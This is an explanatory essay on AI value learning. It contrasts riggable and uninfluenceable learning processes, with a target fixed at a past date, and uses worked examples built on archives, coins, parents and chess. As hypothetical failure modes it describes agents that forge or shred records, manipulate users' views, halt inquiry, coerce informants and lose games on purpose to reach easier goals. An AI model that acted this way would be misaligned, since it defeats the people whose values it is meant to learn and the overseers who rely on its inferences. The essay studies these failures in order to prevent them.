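# Riggable and uninfluenceable learning of values fixed in the past

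## A target in the past and the evidence that remains

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which designers give an agent a way to work out from evidence what certain people want, instead of writing out its goal in advance. The agent then acts on its best estimate. The designers still have to decide whose values count and, because people change their minds, as of what date. They can choose a date in the past, such as the first of January last year. That day is the reference date, and the values those people held then are the agent's target. The agent cannot change what they valued on that date, but it can change the letters, recordings and brain scans from which it learns what they valued.

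A record is any present trace of the past people. The agent's learning process is the rule that turns what it has done and seen into probabilities about its target. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process riggable when the agent's choices can push the expected result in a particular direction. They call it uninfluenceable when it amounts to finding out a fact about the world that the agent's choices cannot affect. The agent cannot change what somebody valued last January, but whether its process for learning those values is riggable or uninfluenceable depends on how it treats the records.

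### Why a designer might look backwards

An agent meant to satisfy what people will want later can change what they will want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. An assistant that maximises her future satisfaction would do better to soothe her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and feels fine about it, than to choose between the two requests. Alice would then endorse the result, even though she might have found it horrifying at the start.

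Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with a numerical example in which an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially scores the first dose of conspiracy content at −100, but once converted, he scores each further dose at +100. If the system's objective adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, the best policy when planning over three or more steps is to convert him and keep him converted. If only Bob's final judgment counts, converting him is the best policy even with a single step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between this second objective and the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people rate an answer after reading it, when the chatbot may already have flattered them.

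Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, had already stated the general problem that an agent acting on its current values while still learning its future ones has a motive to manipulate the learning. The same problem arises if the designers ask about a whole civilisation instead of one user. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It also considers the simpler idea of having the AI predict what civilisations will think in a thousand years, and rejects it partly because the AI's own conduct would affect the answer.

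Moving the date into the past removes this motive, because the agent can still change people but cannot change its target by doing so. However, the target may be a bad one, and it will stay bad. Carroll and colleagues discuss an objective that scores everything by the person's initial values, and they imagine a therapy chatbot that pursues this objective for a user named Charlie. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy habits of thought when the chatbot learned his values, it will go on encouraging them, even if he was bound to question them later. In Arbital's version, ancient Greeks instruct a superintelligence to optimise for glorious deaths in battle. The agent also still has some reasons to influence living people. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would come to hate it if he became one. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push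 him into a life that he then dislikes.

The designer gets a fairly narrow benefit in return: nobody can change the target by influencing what people think. That is still worth having, if the benefit is real.

### Two envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference that the date makes with an envelope. Suppose that designers tell a new agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago. If the agent properly obeys, its learning process is uninfluenceable: the words went onto the paper before the agent took its first action, and all it can do is find out what they were. Now suppose that the instruction concerns the reward that somebody will write in the envelope in an hour's time. The agent can pick up a pen and write in whatever reward is easiest to collect, which makes the process highly riggable. (They add a third envelope, for the reward that people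 would have written if they had never switched the agent on, and this one is uninfluenceable again.)

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used an envelope to show how an agent can have a goal without knowing what it is. In his version, reproduced in a reader's 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, the agent's final goal is to realise the values described in the envelope. It does not know those values at first, but it can form hypotheses about them and give each a probability.

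Much depends on whether the agent properly obeys the instruction. An hour is long enough for it to replace the sheet in the past envelope with one of its own before opening the envelope. If it is really following the instruction, it will recognise that the new sheet carries no information about what was written on the old one. But its designers may have unintentionally built it to maximise whatever reward it finds on opening the envelope. Such an agent is in effect working from the future envelope, whatever wording the designers used. Neither agent can change the past, but they differ in what they take the sheet of paper to be evidence of.

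### From past people to present action

A real archive involves more steps than an envelope. People in the past left traces of their values when they wrote letters, voted at meetings, spent money and talked into tape recorders. Some of those traces survive as records, while others are lost to fires, damp and clear-outs. The agent looks at some of the surviving records, and its learning process turns what it sees into a posterior, which is a set of probabilities over the possible targets given the evidence. The agent then takes the action that scores best by those probabilities.

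The agent cannot change the people's past values or what they wrote in 1950, but it can interfere with the evidence that remains. It can shred a diary, or open one box of letters and leave another shut. It can also forge a letter dated 1950 and put it in the box, where it will look much like the others. These actions don't change the target, but they can change what the agent ends up pursuing, because the agent acts on its posterior and has no other access to the target.

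Even an archive that nobody has touched does not yield values by itself. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning a complete statement of human values from behaviour, doubts that pointing an agent to all the data from the past would spare designers the work of writing values down. Many different goals fit the same set of actions, and although a brain scan contains more information, somebody has to specify how to read it. On this view, those choices are not facts that the agent can simply learn, and designers can get them wrong. The objection seems sound to me, and it applies to tamper-proof and past-dated designs alike. But it is separable from the problem of tampering, and the worked example below sets it aside by assuming a letter that names a goal in plain words and has a known error rate.

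[Correction to the last sentence above, which came out garbled. It should read: "The objection applies to past and present targets alike, but it is separate from tampering, and the worked example below sets it aside by assuming a letter that names a goal in plain words and has a known error rate."]

### The terms, and Bayes' rule

Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that alternates between acting and observing. Its history is the sequence of its actions and observations. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing the next action, given the history so far. An environment is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent. It gives the probability of each possible next observation, given any history and next action. When the evidence is older than the agent, an environment includes facts about the past, such as what the people wanted and what is written in the letter in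 the drawer. A reward function gives a score to each complete history, and each candidate account of the target is one reward function.

The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior, a probability for each environment before any evidence comes in, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

P(environment | history) = P(history | environment) × P(environment) / P(history)

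An environment gains probability to the extent that it made the agent's observations more likely than the alternatives did. The denominator, P(history), is the average of these likelihoods over all the environments, weighted by the prior, and it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. The likelihoods cover only the observations and take the agent's actions as given, so the agent's choice to open a drawer is not itself evidence about the contents.

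### The archive example

Suppose that the past people wanted one of two things. Goal E is easy to achieve, and pursuing it is worth 10 if E is what they wanted. Goal H is hard, and pursuing it is worth only 4 even if H is what they wanted. Pursuing the wrong goal is worth 0. The agent's prior gives each goal a probability of 1/2. The archive holds one unread letter, which names the true goal with 90% accuracy, whichever goal that is. This makes four possible environments:

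| What the people wanted | What the letter names | Prior probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E | E | 0.45 |
| E | H | 0.05 |
| H | H | 0.45 |
| H | E | 0.05 |

If the agent opens the letter and it names E, the two environments with an H letter are ruled out. The remaining two had a combined prior of 0.50, so the posterior probability that the people wanted E is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. By the same arithmetic, if the letter names H, the probability that they wanted H is 0.9.

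After an E letter, pursuing E is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and pursuing H is worth 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. After an H letter, pursuing H is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and pursuing E is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. Each letter turns up half the time, so honest reading is worth (9 + 3.6) / 2 = 6.3 on average. If the agent leaves the letter shut, its best option is to pursue E, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5.

Reading the letter helps because an H letter changes what the agent does. Pursuing H is the better bet only when the probability of H exceeds 10/14, or about 71%, so a letter that was more accurate than a coin toss but below that threshold would leave the agent pursuing E whatever it read. A letter that was always accurate would raise the value to 7.

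The example is modeled on a story in Armstrong and colleagues, in which a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. In that story, the parent's answer determines which career is right. The letter in the archive, however, is only fallible evidence about a goal that the people already had when one of them wrote it.

The agent expects 9 after reading an E letter and 3.6 after reading an H letter, which is less than the 5 it could expect before opening anything. Whether this gives the agent a reason to interfere depends on what it would believe after interfering, and therefore on its learning process.

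One possible learning process, the naive rule, takes each record at face value and ignores any part the agent played in producing, choosing or removing it. Under this rule, a letter that names E makes E 90% likely, however the letter got there. *New year, new research agenda post* describes a similar simplification about living people: if designers model people as impossible to manipulate, an AI that maximises what they seem to want will be "incredibly manipulative", because approval gained by deceit is treated like any other approval. Full Bayesian updating, by contrast, takes account of everything the agent knows about how a record reached it, including the agent's own actions. If the agent has only opened and read the letter, both rules give 0.9 to the goal that the letter names, and honest reading is worth 6.3 under either.

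## When the agent can steer what it learns

The naive rule and full Bayesian updating are both learning processes, but so are many things that nobody would ordinarily call learning. Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process as a conditional probability distribution over reward functions, given a complete history, which runs from the agent's first action to its last observation:

P(R | hₙ, ρ)

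Here R is a reward function, hₙ is a complete history of n actions and n observations, and ρ (rho) is the learning process. The definition does not restrict where the probabilities come from. They might come from Bayes' rule and a careful theory of how archives decay, or from a table that somebody filled in at random.

In *Learning and manipulating learning*, the post that introduced the paper, Armstrong imagines an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can write "cake" or "death" on the ground, choosing whichever is easier to provide, and then treat the written word as the answer. This fits the definition, because after any history in which the AI reads "death" on the ground, the reward function for death has probability 1. *Rigged reward learning* describes a robot with a switch that determines whether it should tidy or cook. Cooking brings a higher expected reward,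 so the robot sets the switch to "cook" itself.

Armstrong considered reserving the word "learning" for better-behaved processes. He decided against it because people generally count "ask your programmer" as a way of learning, even though an agent can influence its programmer. The paper therefore starts from the broad definition and then looks for conditions that a good learning process should meet.

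### The coin

Somebody tosses a coin and leaves it on a rock. An hour later, the agent can visit the coin for a few minutes, and it must predict which face will be showing an hour after the visit. A sensible prior gives each face a probability of 1/2. If the agent last saw heads, it should be certain of heads. This looks like a simple case of learning, because it has a prior, an observation and an update.

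However, the agent can also turn the coin over during its visit. This doesn't change any of the probabilities above, so the same update rule applies whether the agent only reads the coin or also sets it. If the agent turns the coin to heads, for example, the last thing it sees is heads, and the coin will still show heads an hour later.

A problem arises when the coin determines the agent's goal. In a second version of the example, heads makes one reward function correct and tails another. The coin has already landed, and the agent can look at it, leave it alone, or set it to the face the agent prefers.

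| Action | Final probability of the heads goal | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look | 1 or 0, equally likely | 1/2 |
| Do not look | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Set to heads | 1 | 1 |
| Set to tails | 0 | 0 |

Looking makes the agent more certain of its final goal, whose variance is 0 if the agent looks and 1/4 if it doesn't. But unlike setting the coin, looking does not favour either goal on average.

### The condition

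Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the following sum, taken over all complete histories hₙ, comes out the same for every policy π:

Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × eᵨ(hₙ)

The symbols mean the following:

- hₘ is the history so far, after m actions and m observations. At the start it is empty.
- π (pi) is the agent's policy.
- ξ (xi) is the agent's prior over environments.
- P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) is the probability that events will end in the complete history hₙ, if the agent follows π from here on.
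- eᵨ(hₙ) is the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by the probability that the learning process gives it after hₙ.

The last item is itself a reward function. In the archive example, after the agent reads an E letter, this function scores any course of events as 0.9 times its score under the reward function for E plus 0.1 times its score under the one for H. The whole sum is therefore the mixture of goals the agent should expect to end up with. If two policies give different mixtures, the process is riggable.

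With two different candidate goals, the condition means that no policy can change the average final probability of either. With more candidates, it is a little looser. If a third reward function is an exact half-and-half mixture of the first two, a process could replace certainty about the third with even odds on the other two without changing the sum. An agent that maximises its expected score and has nothing more to learn would act the same way in either case.

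The sum has to be independent of the policy from every point in the history. A process that looks fair at first but becomes steerable after some discovery fails this condition from the start, because one available policy is to wait for the discovery and then steer.

Whether a process is riggable also depends on the prior and on what the agent can do, so inspecting the update rule isn't enough to tell. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot rewarded for letting authorised users into the secret parts of the forum. The bot judges a user to be authorised if the user knows the password. The learning process is unriggable while the bot can only check passwords or send users one fixed message asking for them. If the bot can send any message it likes, its best policy is to tell every user the password and then let them all in, even though the rule for judging users hasn't changed.

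### Conservation of expected evidence

The condition adapts a general law of probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls it conservation of expected evidence, in an essay of that name: the average posterior must equal the prior. The derivation is short. If a claim is true, then it is true either alongside a given piece of evidence or without it, and those two probabilities add up to the probability of the claim. Writing each of them as a conditional probability gives:

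P(claim) = P(claim | evidence) × P(evidence) + P(claim | no evidence) × P(no evidence)

The right-hand side is the average posterior. In the archive, an E letter would raise the probability of goal E to 0.9 and an H letter would lower it to 0.1. Each letter is equally likely, so the average is 0.5, the same probability the agent started with.

Yudkowsky illustrates a violation with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Prosecutors treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a virtuous life as proof too, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. The two findings cannot both raise the probability of guilt. If a virtuous life is evidence of witchcraft, a wicked life must be evidence against it.

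Yudkowsky concludes that no plan, however cunning, can lead someone to expect greater confidence, on average, in a "fixed proposition". This covers which way the coin landed, which is fixed by the time the agent arrives, but not which face it will show an hour after the visit, which is not fixed while the agent can still turn it over.

An agent that sets the coin doesn't violate the laws of probability. If it has already decided to turn the coin to heads, its probability of heads is 1 both before and after the visit. The mismatch appears only when policies are compared, because a single prior cannot equal average posteriors of both 1 and 0. Armstrong points out that an event like "flip to heads" has no well-defined probability for an agent that is still deciding whether to do it. Unriggability avoids this problem by requiring a single prior that equals the average posterior under every policy.

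In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) proves a result in the other direction. A shift from a prior to a set of posteriors can count as conditioning, the ordinary Bayesian way of updating on evidence, if and only if a general form of the reflection principle connects the prior to the posteriors. Roughly, the reflection principle requires a person's present probabilities to agree with the ones they expect to hold later. Probabilities that satisfy the averaging property can therefore always be modelled as learning from some evidence, though that evidence need not bear on anything the designers care about.

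### What the agent believes halfway through

Armstrong and colleagues define learning processes only on complete histories, but an agent has to act before its history is complete. If the process is unriggable, the agent can estimate its current goal by taking the history so far, choosing any policy for the remaining steps, and averaging over the ways the history might end. The estimate is the same whichever policy it chooses. If the process is riggable, the estimate depends on what the agent is going to do next. Before the agent touches the coin, the definition doesn't settle whether the heads goal has a probability of 1/2, 1 or 0.

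The estimates in an unriggable process form a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. However she chooses her bets, on average she will have as much money after the next bet as she has now. Similarly, the agent can decide which letters to open and in what order, and its estimate may change a lot as it reads, but it cannot choose an action that moves the estimate towards E on average.

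An agent whose learning process is unriggable still has a reason to investigate. It benefits from reading the letter in the archive because it can act on what it finds, even though reading the letter leaves the average probability of E at 1/2.

### A child with two parents

Armstrong and colleagues develop their main example from the child choosing between banking and medicine. The child takes a single action, asking either the mother or the father. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child adopts that answer as its goal. There are four possible histories, one for each combination of parent and answer. There are also four possible environments, because each parent may be disposed to give either answer. Banking scores 10 and medicine scores 1, whichever parent the child asks.

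Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child already knows about its parents. Suppose it is certain that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". Only two histories are then possible. The expected goal is banker if the child asks its mother and doctor if it asks its father. The sum in the definition therefore depends on the policy, so the process is riggable. This conclusion changes if the parents are sure to agree, or if the child has no idea what either will say.

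The child learns nothing from the answer, because it knew beforehand what each parent would say. It picks its career by picking which parent to ask. To see which one it will pick, one needs the value of a policy, which Armstrong and colleagues define as follows:

V = Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × Σ P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R(hₙ)

The first sum runs over complete histories and the second over reward functions. The formula scores each history by the goals that the agent holds at the end of it. An action can therefore raise the value either by doing well on a goal or by leading the agent to end up with an easier goal. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1, so the child asks its mother.

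So far the child has lost nothing by steering, because asking either parent costs the same. Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever goal is correct:

| Action | Score under the banker goal | Score under the doctor goal | Goal the child adopts | Value to the child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

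Asking the father is better by 1 whether the child ought to become a banker or a doctor. The child still asks its mother, because it compares the 9 in the first row with the 1 in the second, even though those scores belong to different goals. It would make the same choice for any penalty below 9.

Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does this relative to another policy if, for every reward function the learning process might select, its best possible result is worse than the other policy's worst possible result. A gamble that usually turns out badly does not meet this demanding standard, because it could turn out well.

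Rohin Shah's summary of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter illustrates the loss with a more familiar example. Sandra has a project to do, and her teacher Trisha sets the deadline. If Sandra could not influence Trisha, her best plan would be to start work today, whatever the deadline. But she can ask a leading question. If she asks whether the project is due next week or the week after, Trisha might well say "next week" when she would otherwise have said "this week". So Sandra spends today getting a later deadline instead of working on the project, which wastes a day relative to any fixed deadline.

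An agent can also steer its learning by choosing not to find something out. In the cake-or-death story, the AI faces two guards, one of whom always lies. It plans to investigate until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, then ask that guard what people prefer and accept the answer. Suppose it is already 98% sure that the red guard is truthful, expects him to say "cake", and would find death much easier to provide. Its best policy is then to stop investigating, because reaching 99% would commit it to cake. If it is powerful enough, it can do even better by taking control of the guard and forcing him to say "death". It can take its time doing this, since nothing obliges it to update in the meantime.

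### Why an unriggable process avoids certain losses

Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that an agent never sacrifices reward with certainty if its learning process is unriggable and it maximises the value defined above.

The agent chooses a poor policy, which sacrifices reward to a good one. Under each candidate goal, the good policy's worst result beats the poor policy's best result, so we can set a pass mark between them. A mixture of goals gets the same mixture of their pass marks, so a half-and-half mixture of two goals has a pass mark halfway between theirs.

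The good policy scores above the pass mark for whatever mixture of goals the agent ends up with, and the poor policy scores below it. Averaged over the possible endings, the good policy is worth more than its average pass mark, and the poor policy is worth less than its own. The average pass mark depends only on the average mixture of goals, which is the same under both policies if the process is unriggable. The good policy is therefore worth more than the poor one, and an agent that maximised value would have chosen it.

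The example of the child with the penalty shows where the proof needs its assumption. With pass marks of 9.5 for the banker goal and 0.5 for the doctor goal, the mother's 9 fails and the father's 1 passes, as they should. But the child's choice of parent also determines which pass mark applies, so the failing score can be higher than the passing one.

The proposition rules out only losses that are certain under every candidate goal. An unriggable process may still allow other kinds of manipulation.

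### One relabelling away

The child without the penalty also had a riggable learning process, but the child sacrificed nothing. So a riggable process need not guarantee a loss with its original reward functions. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that a learning process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

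A relabelling replaces each reward function with another and keeps the probabilities the same. If a history gave 70% probability to one reward function, it now gives 70% to that function's replacement. The relabelling must also preserve mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two reward functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

One direction of the theorem follows quickly from the previous result. If a process is unriggable, the average mixture of goals is the same under every policy. After a relabelling of this kind, the new average mixture is also the same under every policy, so the relabelled process is still unriggable and cannot lead to a certain loss.

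The proof of the other direction starts with a riggable process and finds the last point at which the agent can still steer it. At that point, two actions lead to different average mixtures of reward functions. The proof constructs new reward functions that depend only on which of these actions the agent takes. Each gives the first action exactly 1 less reward than the second. The proof then sets their overall levels so that the first action leads the agent to reward functions with high levels and the second to ones with low levels.

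For the child without the penalty, the construction gives these scores:

| Action | Score under the new banker goal | Score under the new doctor goal | Goal the child adopts | Value to the child |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the mother | 1 | −1 | Banker | 1 |
| Ask the father | 2 | 0 | Doctor | 0 |

Asking the mother is worse by 1 under both goals, but the child still asks her because 1 is more than 0. The parents and the child's way of interpreting their answers have not changed.

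The theorem describes a learning process and doesn't by itself predict how a given agent will behave. The replacement goals are artificial, and an agent with ordinary goals may never face a choice like the one in the table. If banking and medicine were equally rewarding, and asking either parent carried the same penalty, the child would have no reason to prefer one parent to the other. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly objected that the cake-or-death story starts from a bad incentive scheme, since it gives more points for killing people than for making cake.

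That is true up to a point, and designers who knew all the candidate goals could check whether any of them made steering worthwhile. But designers who rely on value learning have little reason to expect that all the candidate goals will be equally easy to achieve, and the two goals in the archive are not. The theorem does establish that a riggable process has no built-in protection against the agent throwing value away. Whether the agent does so depends on the candidate goals.

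An observer also cannot diagnose rigging from the agent's behaviour alone. For any learning process, one can write down a single reward function that scores each complete history by the goals the agent would hold at the end of it. The child with the penalty behaves exactly like a child with one fixed goal, worth 9 if its mother says "banker" and 1 if its father says "doctor". This second child is not rigging anything, because it simply likes hearing its mother say "banker". Armstrong and colleagues note that one cannot tell from the combined reward function whether the learning process behind it is riggable, which is why their paper assesses learning processes rather than behaviour.

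In Shah's account, the problem instead arises when designers train an agent to score well under an imperfect update rule that the training leaves unchanged. He gives the example of Alice, who prefers apples to bananas, and a robot that infers her taste from whichever fruit she eats. Apples are easier for the robot to grip, so it throws away the bananas, sees Alice eat an apple, and concludes that she prefers apples. The conclusion is true, but the robot would have reached it whatever she liked. Shah proposes training the agent's updating along with its actions, so that it does best by finding out what Alice wants. He adds that a badly specified prior or update rule could still cause harm.

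This seems the more useful diagnosis when there is a fact to learn. Alice had a preference before the robot touched the fruit bowl, and a robot that accounted for its own influence would learn nothing about that preference from watching her eat the only fruit left. But that remedy doesn't help if the agent's instructions make its goal depend on the face the coin finally shows. An agent that turns the coin to heads and concludes that its goal is heads has then made no mistake in updating. The designers would have to change what the coin is supposed to be evidence of, for example by making the goal depend on how the coin first landed.

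## When learning tracks a fact the agent cannot change

If the agent's goal depends on how the coin first landed, turning the coin over does not change the goal. An agent that turns it over before looking only loses information, though it may then never find out which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the correct reward function depends on the environment alone, and the agent's actions and observations only help it work out which environment it is in.

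### The value map

The definition starts from a value map, a rule that gives the correct reward function for each environment. Armstrong and colleagues write it as η (eta). In its general form, the map gives each reward function R a probability, P(R | η, μ), where μ (mu) is an environment, because a description of the environment may not fully determine which reward function is correct.

The agent never sees the environment directly. It sees a history, so it has to average the value map over the environments that the history leaves possible:

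P(R | hₙ, η, ξ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

The sum is over environments, and the last factor is the posterior from Bayes' rule. Given the prior ξ, a learning process ρ is uninfluenceable if some value map makes this formula equal P(R | hₙ, ρ) for every reward function R and every complete history hₙ.

In the archive example, the value map assigns goal E to the two environments where the people wanted E, and goal H to the other two. Averaging this map over the posterior after an E letter gives E a probability of 0.9, as before.

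The formula excludes more learning rules when the agent can write letters as well as read them. Suppose the agent writes a letter and then reads it back. It already knows what it wrote, so it learns nothing about the environment from reading the letter, and its posterior is the same whether it wrote "E" or "H". Any value map must therefore give E the same probability in both cases. Full Bayesian updating does this, giving E a probability of 0.5 in each case, but the naive rule gives 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other, so no value map can reproduce it.

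Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who studied similar problems under the name of reward tampering, use a model with a separate component for the user's true reward function, which affects the data the agent receives. In *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Armstrong (2020) matches his environment and value map, taken together, to Everitt and Hutter's environment and user's reward function. In his version, the user's values are part of the environment, and the value map only has to pick them out.

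### Uncertainty about the starting state

An earlier definition, in *Uninfluenceable agents*, describes a world that passes through a series of states, which the agent may see only in part. A learning process is initial-state determined if the agent's uncertainty about the reward function comes only from its uncertainty about the starting state, s₀. In symbols, there is some function f for which:

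P(R | h) = Σ f(R | s) × P(s₀ = s | h)

This has the same shape as the formula for the value map, with starting states in place of environments.

A target in the past fits this form easily. The people held their values before the agent took its first action, so a modeller can include those values in the description of the starting state, even if no trace of them survives. The function f then picks them out. Armstrong (2018) observes in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* that the starting state is independent of the agent's policy.

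However, the learning process has the required form only if the agent uses full Bayesian updating, and putting a past date in its instructions does not make it do so.

In *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) criticised cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which a machine serves a person's reward function while inferring it from what the person does. He worried that an AI could force people to confirm whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. Jessica Taylor replied in the comments that the design treats the true reward function as a historical fact.

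Taylor's AI assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin. Giving them heroin is worth 5 if they like it and −5 if they don't, and not giving it is worth 0. Afterwards the person will say whether they like heroin, and they will be right 80% of the time, whether or not they have had any. Giving heroin therefore has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. It also doesn't change the probability of a "yes", which is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% either way, so the AI doesn't give the person heroin.

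In the same discussion, Paul Christiano argued more generally that learning is unbiased if the AI's actions do not affect the values it is learning about, for example because those values were fixed before it first acted. In his view, an AI that accepts whatever people say about their preferences has replaced the usual Bayesian approach with an ad hoc rule. The same is true of an AI that accepts whatever it finds in an archive, however old the documents are.

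Not everyone agrees that values exist at the start to be learned. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents* sketches a pessimistic view in which people construct their deepest values by reflecting over time, so learning them is closer to interpretation than to discovering a historical fact. Another commenter answers that the values are already implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs, and asks why the person should otherwise care how a long process of reflection turns out.

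This disagreement matters less than it might seem for whether the agent can influence the values it learns. If designers want the agent to serve the conclusions that the past people would have reached after reflection, the agent can treat those conclusions as a function of what the people were like on the reference date. The conclusions then depend on the starting state, even if nobody ever reached them. But somebody has to specify what kind of reflection counts, and that choice becomes part of the value map.

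### Rolling the dice in advance

Armstrong shows how to treat future chance events as facts about the starting state too. If somebody rolled all the dice before the agent began, for every state, action and turn, the list of results could be made part of the starting state. Everything afterwards would follow from that state and the agent's actions, so the agent would be uncertain only about which starting state it began with.

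The construction works for any finite number of turns, but applying it mechanically can produce far more states than necessary. In Armstrong's example, this turns a world with five states and two actions into one with 488,281,250 states, when eight would be enough. He also proves that the same processes count as learning about the starting state whichever version is used.

Fixing random outcomes in advance does not make every learning process uninfluenceable. The list determines what would follow each action, but the agent still chooses the action. *Uninfluenceable agents* considers an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm the correct reward function or choose one at random, which it might prefer if learning from the human is slow. Either way, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns only from the human, but not if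 it also accepts the random choice as the answer, even though each goal still has an average probability of 1/2.

One could try to rescue the second process by supposing that the random result always matches what the human would have said. An agent that acts only once could not distinguish this from independent results, because it sees 0 and 1 equally often either way. But the two cases differ in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. *Counterfactuals on pomdp* works through an example with the same layout. After one action has produced a 1, the probability that the other action would have produced a 0 is 1/2 if the results are independent and 0 if they always match.

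The definition in *Uninfluenceable agents* therefore lets a modeller rewrite a model of the world only in ways that preserve these what-if probabilities. Armstrong calls such versions counterfactually equivalent. Rolling the dice in advance produces an equivalent version, but assuming that two independent results always match does not.

### Why an uninfluenceable process is unriggable

Take an uninfluenceable process and any history so far, hₘ. If the agent follows policy π from here on, the expected final probability of a reward function R is:

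Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × P(R | hₙ, ρ)

Now replace the last factor with the value map averaged over environments, and change the order of the sums:

Σ P(R | η, μ) × [Σ P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ)]

The outer sum runs over environments and the inner one over complete histories. The expression in brackets is the average posterior probability of environment μ. By conservation of expected evidence, this equals the probability that μ has now, which leaves:

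Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | hₘ, ξ)

The policy no longer appears in the expression, so no policy can change the expected probability of any reward function, and the learning process is unriggable. Conservation of expected evidence applies here because the agent's actions cannot change which environment it is in.

### Parents who agree, and parents who might not

In the example of the child who asks a parent for career advice, the learning process was riggable when the child knew that its mother would say "banker" and its father would say "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues also give the child two other priors, with the same rule for interpreting the answers.

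In one case the child knows that its parents agree, and it thinks they are equally likely to agree on banking or on medicine. The value map assigns the banker goal to the world where both would say "banker" and the doctor goal to the world where both would say "doctor". The child can learn which world it is in by asking either parent. The process is uninfluenceable, so the child can safely ask whichever parent is nearer.

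In the other case each parent might say either thing, and the child considers all four combinations equally likely:

| Mother would say | Father would say | Goal if the child asks its mother | Goal if the child asks its father |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banker | Banker | Banker | Banker |
| Banker | Doctor | Banker | Doctor |
| Doctor | Banker | Doctor | Banker |
| Doctor | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |

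The child is equally likely to end up with either goal, whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But Armstrong and colleagues use the world in the second row to prove that the process is not uninfluenceable.

Suppose some value map reproduces the child's learning. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", the first two rows remain, equally likely, and the child is certain of the banker goal. The average of two probabilities can be 1 only if both are 1, so the value map must give the banker goal a probability of 1 in the second row. If the child instead asks its father and hears "doctor", the second and fourth rows remain, and the child is certain of the doctor goal. By the same reasoning, the value map must give the doctor goal a probability of 1 in the second row. The two goals cannot both have a probability of 1 in the same row, so no such value map exists.

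When the parents disagree, the child's own choice of parent settles what it ought to become, because no fact about the world does. *Reward function learning the learning process* shows why this could matter in practice. A household robot needs to know whether to cook or wash. It can ask an adult or an infant who answers at random, and it accepts the first answer it gets. The process is unriggable because both answers are equally likely whichever person the robot asks. The robot asks the infant because the infant is closer.

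### Losing at chess on purpose

The robot at least gets an answer to the question it asked. In a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent reverses what it learns. Somebody is about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the agent will play white and its goal will be for white to win. If it lands tails, the agent will play black, with the opposite goal. Before the toss, the agent can choose to invert its goal without changing which side it will play:

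| Agent's choice | Heads: agent plays white | Tails: agent plays black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the goal alone | White should win | White should not win |
| Invert the goal | White should not win | White should win |

Each goal has an average probability of 1/2 under either choice, so the process is unriggable. The agent still inverts its goal, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. This is consistent with the proof that an unriggable process avoids sacrificing reward with certainty, because inverting is not worse under every goal.

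A similar reversal would be disastrous in the archive. Suppose the agent could decide, before opening the letter, to read "E" as "H" and "H" as "E". Each goal would still have an average probability of 1/2, and the agent would still value its plan at 6.3. But it would now pursue H after an E letter and E after an H letter. It would serve the people's real goal only when the letter was wrong, so the true value of its plan would be (0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 10) / 2 = 0.7. The agent values both ways of reading equally, so it would choose whichever one saved it a little effort.

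Ryan Carey, in a comment on Armstrong's comparison of formalisms, offered a guess about the distinction in terms borrowed from the study of cause and effect. A drug that adds a year to half of its patients' lives and takes a year from the other half has an average effect of zero, but it has a large effect on each individual. Carey suggests that an uninfluenceable process is like one with zero individual effect on the reward function, and an unriggable process is like one with zero average effect. (He actually wrote "riggability" for the second, presumably by mistake.)

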